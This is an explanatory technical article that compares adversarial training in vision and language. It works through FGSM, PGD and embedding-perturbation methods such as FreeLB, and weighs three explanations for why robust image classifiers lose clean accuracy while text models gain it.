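# Why adversarial training helps more in language than in vision: the role of discrete inputs

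## What is adversarial training, and what does it perturb in images and in text?

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to increase the model's error. Image classifiers trained this way usually lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas several language models have gained accuracy on unaltered text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) called this contrast surprising in *FreeLB*, noting that accuracy dropped by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while language models improved.

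The contrast between images and text still holds. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of accuracy on images as an unsolved problem. For language, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) credits Zhu and colleagues' training method, FreeLB, with better generalisation in most scenarios.

Adversarial training grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that causes a model to misclassify them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a well-known network's label for a photograph by shifting its pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Adversarial training generates such examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly.

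### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same search with an attacker inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

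Here x is an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution of these pairs, and E is the average over D. θ is the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. δ is the alteration, and S is the set of alterations the attacker may use. For images, S is usually a box, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget is 8/255, which Wang and colleagues give as the default.

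Training alternates between the inner maximisation, which is the attack, and the outer minimisation, which updates the model. For each batch, the algorithm searches for a δ that raises the loss under the current parameters, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered inputs. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because their loss has kinks and the attack only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

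### One attack, worked by hand

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes how the loss changes with each input value, keeps only the sign, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For example, a logistic classifier might have three input features, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant term. It assigns an input to class +1 when its score, the weighted sum of the features, is above zero. The input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) belongs to class +1, and its score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0. The logistic function turns that score into a probability of 0.73 for the correct class, and the loss is 0.31.

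The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.54, 0.27, −0.13), so the loss increases if the first and third values decrease and the second increases. With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves the input to (0.3, 0.7, 0.1). The new score is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.05 = −0.05, the loss is 0.72, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05. No other change of at most 0.3 to each value could lower the score further, because FGSM finds the exact worst case for a logistic classifier.

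The example uses a fairly large change, 0.3, but only three inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each by 8/255 can shift a linear score by about 96 times the average weight, compared with 0.9 times in the example. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way, arguing that in high dimensions many tiny changes add up to one large change in the output.

In a neural network the gradient turns as the input moves, so one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

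$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means clipping each value to its allowed range. In the example, two steps of α = 0.2 move x to (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) and then to (0.2, 0.8, 0.0). Each value has then moved 0.4 from its start, more than the allowed 0.3, so the projection pulls the point back to (0.3, 0.7, 0.1). FGSM reached the same point in one step, as it must when the classifier is linear.

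The outer step is one gradient update on the altered input, with a learning rate of 1, which changes the weights to about (2.15, −0.64, 0.55). The updated classifier gives the original input a score of 1.26. The worst alteration within the same budget now lowers that score only to 0.25, so the input is still classified correctly.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, starting from a random point in the box. The extra steps were justified because networks they trained against FGSM with a large budget overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. Those networks did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD.

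Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker may alter each input within the limit. Mądry and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it. This report's question about images and text concerns clean accuracy.

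### How text enters a model

An image reaches a model as numbers, and adding a small δ to those numbers gives another image. Text must first be converted to numbers, as Jurafsky and Martin describe in their textbook chapter *Transformers*. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's position in a fixed vocabulary. The phrase "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. Each position corresponds to a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix has one row of numbers per token, and multiplying the one-hot vector by this matrix selects the token's row, which is its embedding. The model learns the matrix during training, and all its later layers compute on embeddings.

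Changing a one-hot vector slightly, for example by lowering its 1 to 0.97, gives a vector that no text could produce. Any two different one-hot vectors differ by 1 in exactly two entries, so "good" is as far from "great" as from "table". A budget below 1 per entry therefore permits no word substitutions, while a budget of 1 permits every word in the vocabulary.

Digital images are also discrete. An 8-bit pixel value has 256 levels, and a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 of them. But the levels are ordered and neighbouring levels look almost identical, so treating them as continuous does little harm. The order of tokens in a vocabulary doesn't reflect similarity, so token 4000 need not resemble token 4001.

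### Pixels, embeddings and words

Researchers have dealt with this in two ways. One is to leave the text alone and perturb the embeddings, which are ordinary real-valued vectors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this embedding-space training, and reported higher accuracy on several text-classification tasks. They string the embeddings of a text together into one long vector s and take a single step:

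$$r = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s}\log p(y \mid s;\theta)$$

The vector g points towards a higher probability for the correct label, so the minus sign makes the step lower that probability. Dividing by the length of g means that ε limits the total length of the perturbation, whereas the pixel attacks above limit each value separately. The same ε is therefore not comparable across the two kinds of limit. In the three-input example, a total length of 0.3 lowers the score only to 0.31, while 0.3 per value lowered it to −0.05. Zhu and colleagues also limit the total length, but they take several steps with a projection, as in PGD.

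Unlike pixels, embeddings are learned, so the model could make any perturbation of fixed size ε harmless by growing its embeddings until ε was negligible in comparison. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, while Zhu and colleagues do not rescale them.

The perturbed vector almost never matches a word, because a vocabulary supplies only a finite number of points in a space of, say, 256 dimensions, and a small step from one of them lands in the empty space between. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) counts this as a drawback, since nobody can tell what the attack did. Sato and colleagues had already offered a partial remedy in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) by building each perturbation only from directions that point at existing words. A person can then see which substitute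 words the perturbation moves towards, though it usually reaches none of them.

The other way is to replace actual words and train on the altered text. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) defines the allowed set S as every text that an attacker can reach by swapping words for synonyms. Such an attack might turn "Such an amazing movie!" into "Such an extraordinary film". The attacker may change only a fixed share of the words, commonly 10% or 20%, so a film review of 239 words allows up to 24 swaps at 10%. Because no gradient step moves from one synonym to the next, the attack has to search through combinations and run the model on each candidate. Ivgi and Berant cap the search at 1,000 runs per example during training. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so here too the measured robust accuracy is only an upper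 bound.

Swapping real words also makes it harder to keep the label correct. A shift of eight levels per pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows, but one swapped word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Ivgi and Berant found that an earlier attack, TextFooler, had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review and kept the label "positive", so they filter synonyms more strictly. Zhu and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to perturb embeddings instead, and add that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only edit text. That holds only if the budget ε is large enough to reach neighbouring words. With a small ε, the perturbed embeddings may not include any real substitutions.

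### Defence and regularisation

People use adversarial training for two purposes. As a defence, it protects a deployed model against someone who tampers with its inputs, and robust accuracy is the measure of success. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes it as a defence that adds adversarial examples with their correct labels throughout training, which makes the model more robust but usually loses some accuracy on clean data.

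As a regulariser, adversarial training discourages a model from overfitting its training set, and success is measured by accuracy on clean inputs. Random noise also regularises, but only weakly. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so most noise hardly changes the loss, while an adversarial step is chosen to increase it. Goodfellow and colleagues considered adversarial training both a defence and a regulariser from the start.

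Adversarial training on embeddings can regularise a model without serving as a defence. Miyato and colleagues point out that a perturbed embedding maps to no word, and that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They therefore offer their method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier". Zhu and colleagues also study generalisation rather than security. Much of the contrast between images and text is thus between adversarial training used as a defence in images and as a regulariser in text.

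Mądry and colleagues replace every training image with its adversarially altered version. Miyato and colleagues keep the ordinary loss on unaltered text and add the adversarial loss to it. Goodfellow and colleagues also combined the two losses when training on images, giving them equal weight.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, attribute the contrast solely to the discrete symbols that language models take as input. They argue that an altered text is one a person might really write, while an image with altered pixels differs from the hard cases that occur in the world. This explanation best fits word-substitution training. But the gains that Miyato and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues reported came from embedding-space training, which moves continuous vectors and produces no text.

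## How much accuracy does adversarial training cost image classifiers, and why?

Around 2019, the usual estimate was that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Individual measurements vary. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports a drop from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a weaker network lost more. Its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% after ordinary training to 89.6% after adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255, while robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from zero to 41.9%.

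Tsipras and colleagues also tried batches that were half altered and half unaltered, which is closer to what Miyato and colleagues do with text. At 8/255, clean accuracy came back up to 84.7% and robust accuracy slipped to 37.6%. Keeping unaltered images in the mix therefore recovers about five of the thirteen lost points, which is well short of the gains in language. (AdvProp, a method that treats altered and unaltered images as two separate distributions, gets more out of the same mixture.)

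### How far the gap has closed

Papers on robust models seldom report what the same network would score after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies this score for nearly all of the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the average loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact architecture matches. No robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

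Those averages include many old models. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers rose from 62.6% for 2019 models to 77.4% for 2024 models. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and it omits some stronger results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a large transformer trained on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and artificial ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a convolutional network trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic.

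*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a billion-parameter transformer and web-scale data for ImageNet. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then raised robust accuracy on ImageNet slightly, to 71.5%. Models of more ordinary size do less well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) selected four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers to compare with human observers, and the best of the four was Swin-L, a transformer.

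| Test set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, top of RobustBench | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 500 million samples | 93.7% | 73.7% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |
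| ImageNet, 4/255 (1,000 images) | Swin-L transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

The size of the remaining accuracy gap depends on the baseline. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a standard convolutional network, reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10. The best robust transformer matches it, but the WideResNet had no generated images to train on. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's data reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which leaves the best robust ones 3.7 and 7.1 points behind. These are probably the fairer baselines, since they are also the best results anyone has achieved on the task. Measured against them, the gap has more than halved since 2019 on both datasets, although a typical robust model still loses about eight points.

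Much of the recovery came from data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) replaced images from an older generator with images from a better one, changed almost nothing else, and improved both clean and robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a smaller transformer. With only real CIFAR-10 images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy rose to 88.9% when one image in ten was generated. With only generated images, clean accuracy reached 94.4% and robust accuracy 73.6%. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so ordinary training would probably also have shown part of the 17-point rise in clean accuracy.

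The same experiments varied β, the weight that training gives to robustness. Lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 95.2% and robust accuracy slightly, from 70.7% to 71.2%. With that much data, some of the clean accuracy lost under earlier training settings had not improved robustness.

When a model is trained on synthetic data, some of its gain in robustness may come from generators that produce near-copies of test images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that robust accuracy improves most on the test images that most resemble the generated training images, and that training on the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set can give about as much robustness as training on all of them. It is unclear whether the same is true of clean accuracy.

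### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of the cost, in the form of a small mathematical model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

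The first feature is strong because it equals the label with probability p. Each of the others is weak, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.04 on the side of the correct label. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, so this classifier is right about 99.997% of the time, and ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

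If an attacker can move every feature by up to 2η = 0.08, the change to any one weak feature is tiny compared with its noise, which is more than twelve times as large. But moving all the weak features against the label shifts their centre from 0.04 on the correct side to 0.04 on the wrong side, so their average is wrong 99.997% of the time. The strong feature remains as accurate as before, because a shift of 0.08 can't change the sign of +1 or −1.

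Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this problem. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most e, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, e .$$

For p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The factor of 19 comes from the cases where the two kinds of feature disagree. On unaltered inputs, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by following the weak features in those cases. Under attack, the weak features nearly always indicate the wrong class, so they disagree with the strong feature in the 95% of cases where it is right. A classifier that follows the weak features gets those cases wrong. Because 95% is 19 times 5%, each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy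 by 19 points.

Adversarial training makes the classifier rely only on the strong feature. Any weight on a weak feature adds 0.04 times that weight to the expected score for the correct label, but lets the attacker subtract 0.08 times as much. Training against the attacker therefore drives the weights on the weak features to zero. The resulting classifier is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, which is five points below the clean accuracy of ordinary training. More data would not help, because the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is a property of the distribution.

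Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens in the MNIST dataset. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. With ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was robust, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in a linear classifier, though on the full ten-digit task, adversarial training with small budgets slightly raised clean accuracy.

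For deep networks the evidence is more indirect. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the pixels a robust network is most sensitive to trace edges and other visible structure, while those for an ordinary network look like noise. They concluded that robust networks rely more on features that people also use. Results from Reznik and colleagues limit that conclusion. They generated images on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the images that involved it, each model matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, about chance, whereas the majority answer of other participants matched 85% to 87% of the time. These images were chosen to expose each model's mistakes, so they exaggerate the mismatch. But 17 other robust models, not used to make the images, also matched participants' choices less often than participants matched one another's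 (67% against 81%).

The theorem requires useful weak features, an attack budget large enough to reverse them, and no robust feature good enough to replace them. It doesn't require continuous inputs, since one could build the same model from yes-or-no features, provided the attacker may flip enough of them. Continuity lets the attack work with a small budget and makes it hard to notice, because the attacker can change all 10,000 features slightly. The model's one discrete feature is also its robust one, since an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot flip it.

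### Too few examples to learn the right shape

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack changes which label is the best guess for an input, so no classifier can be best on both altered and unaltered inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues object that this does not match real images. Changing each pixel by a few levels normally leaves a photograph of a horse looking like a horse, so a classifier that does well on both ought to exist. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that even where such a classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from weak features and would lose some of it when robust training removes those features.

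On CIFAR-10, both of Raghunathan and colleagues' networks labelled 100% of the unaltered training images correctly, and the adversarially trained one also labelled 100% of the attacked training images correctly. Its lower accuracy on new images therefore came from poorer generalization, not from a lack of capacity.

To show how this could happen, they built a regression problem in which the same predictor is best with or without an attacker. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small fixed distance to either side of one. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise. An attacker may move an input between a whole number and the two points beside it, which never changes the correct output. The ideal predictor is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number.

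With 40 training examples, nearly all of them whole numbers, ordinary training fits a straight line. The line is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and slightly wrong at the rare points beside them. Adversarial training has to keep the prediction flat around every example, so it fits steps. Steps are the right kind of answer, but they are more complicated than a line, and with so few examples the fitted curve is wrong at whole numbers missing from the training set. Its error on unaltered inputs is therefore higher. With 25,000 examples, the training set covers all the whole numbers, and the adversarially trained predictor has the lower error. Since the loss is convex, training can't get stuck in a false minimum, so the higher error with 40 examples must come from the shortage of data.

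If adversarial training lowers accuracy because data is scarce, more data should reduce the drop in accuracy, even without labels. In the staircase problem, Raghunathan and colleagues used an ordinary predictor to label 1,000 extra inputs, then trained a robust predictor on all the data, which removed most of the disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, they found that the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more of the training set, at perturbation budgets of up to 4/255, though other experiments on sample size suggest the opposite. The later success of synthetic images also fits this explanation, but it doesn't account for the gap that remains even with hundreds of millions of generated images. Generated images may be poor substitutes for new photographs, or the shortage of data may be only one of several causes.

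This account assumes that the attacker's allowed changes preserve the correct answer, and that a predictor that accounts for these changes is more complicated than one that doesn't. It also requires a notion of which inputs are close together, since this makes a straight line simpler than a staircase. It doesn't require continuity, because the inputs in the staircase problem form a finite list.

When Raghunathan and colleagues changed the problem so that the correct output was the same everywhere, the robust predictor became a flat line, and adversarial training gave lower error at every sample size. Adversarial training can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the required invariance makes the answer simpler or more complicated. Text and images could differ in this way for reasons unrelated to discreteness. For instance, ignoring synonym swaps might make a sentiment classifier simpler,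 while ignoring pixel changes might make an image classifier more complicated.

### Boundaries that are too smooth

The remaining account concerns the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier switches from one label to another. For a small budget ε per pixel, a first-order approximation of the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

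The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises a loss that changes quickly as the input changes. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) uses a similar expansion to divide adversarial training into a part that positions the decision boundary and a part that smooths the classifier's output. Some smoothing is useful, but the output must change between classes, and where two classes lie close together, it must change over a short distance.

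*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes what happens if the budget is larger than that distance. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with class +1 to the right of a true boundary at 0. If a training example of class +1 is at 0.05 and the budget is 0.1, the attacker can move it to −0.05, which is inside class −1, but training still labels it +1. Unless a nearby example of class −1 prevents it, the learned boundary moves to −0.05 or further left. Every unaltered training example is still on the correct side, but new inputs between −0.05 and 0 get the wrong label. This matches the perfect training accuracy and lower test accuracy that Raghunathan and colleagues reported, so their CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with both accounts.

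Bartoldson and colleagues checked by hand whether a budget of 8/255 is enough to change a photograph's true class. Attacks on their best network fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to label the attacked images, and by the researchers' criterion 727 no longer showed the labelled object recognisably. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a picture of something else. The count is rough because the people were all members of the research team, but it suggests that an attack within this budget can make the label wrong for about 7% of the test set, at least when it targets a highly robust network. Preliminary results suggested that attacks during training create such images too.

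*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) cites a 2022 finding by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by widening the margin, the distance from an example to the decision boundary, more than robustness requires along certain directions. In one of their toy problems, the margin along one direction grows without limit. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the excess grows with ε and that examples near the boundary are affected most, with their altered versions landing well inside the other class's region.

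If excess margin is the cause, training that limits it should recover clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method, as summarised in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), adds a helper example to training for each attacked one. The helper lies in the same direction as the attack but twice as far from the original image, and an ordinarily trained network supplies its label. This limits how far training pushes the boundary from the image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues instead weakened the attack on training images near the boundary. Clean accuracy rose and robustness barely changed, whereas weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness considerably. This is the most direct evidence for the boundary account, because the experiment changed only the suspected cause. It also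 means that part of the accuracy loss is avoidable, so the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues cannot fully explain it.

Of the three accounts, this one depends most on inputs being continuous. Margins are distances, and the formula above uses derivatives with respect to the input, which exist only if inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. But the mislabelling central to this account can also happen with discrete inputs, as it did when the TextFooler swap reversed a film review's meaning but kept its label.

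Miyato and colleagues' embedding perturbations for language models raise the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient, so training on them smooths the model by penalising steep changes in the loss, as pixel-space training does. Their classifiers still gained accuracy, so smoothing in itself can't be what harms image classifiers. The boundary account can explain this difference only if perturbation budgets are large compared with the distance between classes for images but small for embeddings.

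## How much does perturbing word embeddings improve language models?

Perturbing word embeddings usually raises a language model's clean accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points. Some published gains are larger, but many of those were measured on development data, which researchers also use to choose their settings, and several shrank on held-out test sets. Miyato and colleagues began this line of work in 2016 with text classifiers. FreeLB, SMART and ALUM later applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

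### One step on rescaled embeddings

Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. They first trained it to predict the next word in labelled and unlabelled texts, then trained it to classify. Their baseline had the same architecture and pretraining, and they tuned its dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off a random part of a network at each training step.

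Before any attack, their method rescales the embedding of each word k:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here f_j is the frequency of word j in the training texts. After rescaling, the embeddings have mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, weighted by word frequency.

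Without rescaling, the model could make the attack harmless by making its embeddings larger. Suppose the embeddings of "good" and "bad" are 1 apart and ε is 0.5, so an attack can move "good" halfway to "bad". Multiplying all the embeddings by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 would leave the model's outputs the same, but the attack would cover only one two-hundredth of the distance. Rescaling does not raise accuracy by itself. On IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the baseline's error was 7.39% with rescaling and 7.33% without.

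The attack is then a single gradient step of length ε, and an ε of 5 worked well on IMDB. The average IMDB review has 239 words, so a perturbation spread evenly over it moves each word by about 0.3. A rescaled embedding of 256 numbers has a length of about 16, which puts two unrelated words about 23 apart. Even if the whole perturbation fell on one word, it would move that word by only 5, so the attack shifts words slightly without replacing any.

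Miyato and colleagues tested five datasets. Elec contains reviews of electronic products, RCV1 contains news articles, Rotten Tomatoes contains snippets of film reviews, and DBpedia contains descriptions from Wikipedia. The figures are test error rates, so lower is better. The columns headed "virtual" show results for a variant that needs no labels.

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual | Adversarial and virtual |
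|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not tested |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets. On IMDB, it made 295 fewer mistakes than the baseline across 25,000 test reviews. The direction of the perturbation mattered, because random noise on the same labelled reviews lowered the error only to 7.20%.

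Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. Pretraining on next-word prediction places "good" and "bad" close together because they fit into the same sentences. "Bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" in the baseline, but the nineteenth after adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues' explanation is that training pushes the two words apart so that a small perturbation can't turn "good" into "bad". An image classifier can't move its inputs apart in this way, because its pixel values are fixed. The rearrangement may plausibly contribute to the gain in accuracy, but nobody has shown that it does.

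### The variant without labels

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label in order to know which direction raises the loss. Virtual adversarial training instead looks for the small change that most alters the model's own prediction, and penalises the alteration:

$$L_{\text{virtual}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s)\;\big\|\;p(\cdot \mid s + r)\,\big], \qquad r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s+d}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s)\;\big\|\;p(\cdot \mid s + d)\,\big]$$

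KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when they match. The vector s holds the embeddings of the whole text, and d is a tiny random vector. The method needs d because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at s, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction.

A short distance away, the gradient leans towards the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. For example, if the divergence curves ten times as sharply in one direction as in another, a random d of (1, 1) gives a gradient proportional to (10, 1), which is within six degrees of the sharper direction. One such step therefore often approximates the worst perturbation well.

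Because the penalty uses no labels, Miyato and colleagues could also apply it to IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Error fell to 5.91%, about a fifth below the baseline. Part of that improvement comes from the additional reviews, since training with random noise on the labelled and unlabelled reviews gave an error of 6.78%. Choosing the direction of the perturbation adversarially instead of randomly accounts for the remaining 0.87 points.

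On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The labelled snippets are few and short, about 20 words each, and the unlabelled texts came from a pool of 7.9 million Amazon reviews. Each training step used 64 labelled snippets for the ordinary loss and 512 texts for the virtual loss. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the virtual loss outweighed the ordinary loss, so the model learned to give stable answers at the expense of correct ones. Adding the adversarial loss, which, unlike the virtual loss, uses labels, lowered the error to 16.6%, which fits their explanation.

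### FreeLB: several steps for one update

By 2019 much research on language had moved to fine-tuning, in which researchers take a large pretrained transformer and train it briefly on labelled examples of one task. BERT was the standard model for this, and RoBERTa was a version of it trained on roughly ten times as much text. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB for such models. For each batch of texts, it works as follows:

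1. Add a random perturbation to the word embeddings.
2. Run the model on the result. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation and also with respect to the model's parameters.
3. Store the parameter gradient. Move the perturbation a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten it if its total length exceeds ε.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are K stored gradients, then update the parameters once with their average.

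With learning rate τ, embeddings X and successive perturbations δ₀, δ₁ and so on, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big).$$

Ordinary PGD training computes the same intermediate gradients but trains only on the final point. FreeLB uses all of them with almost no extra computation, as if the batch were K times larger, which is why it is called "Free Large-Batch".

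In practice the attack is mild. On MNLI, a task described below, Zhu and colleagues used K = 2, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The random starting perturbation has a length of about 0.12, and the only adversarial step that affects training adds 0.1 in the direction of the gradient. Half of each update therefore comes from embeddings with only random noise added, and half from embeddings with noise plus one adversarial step.

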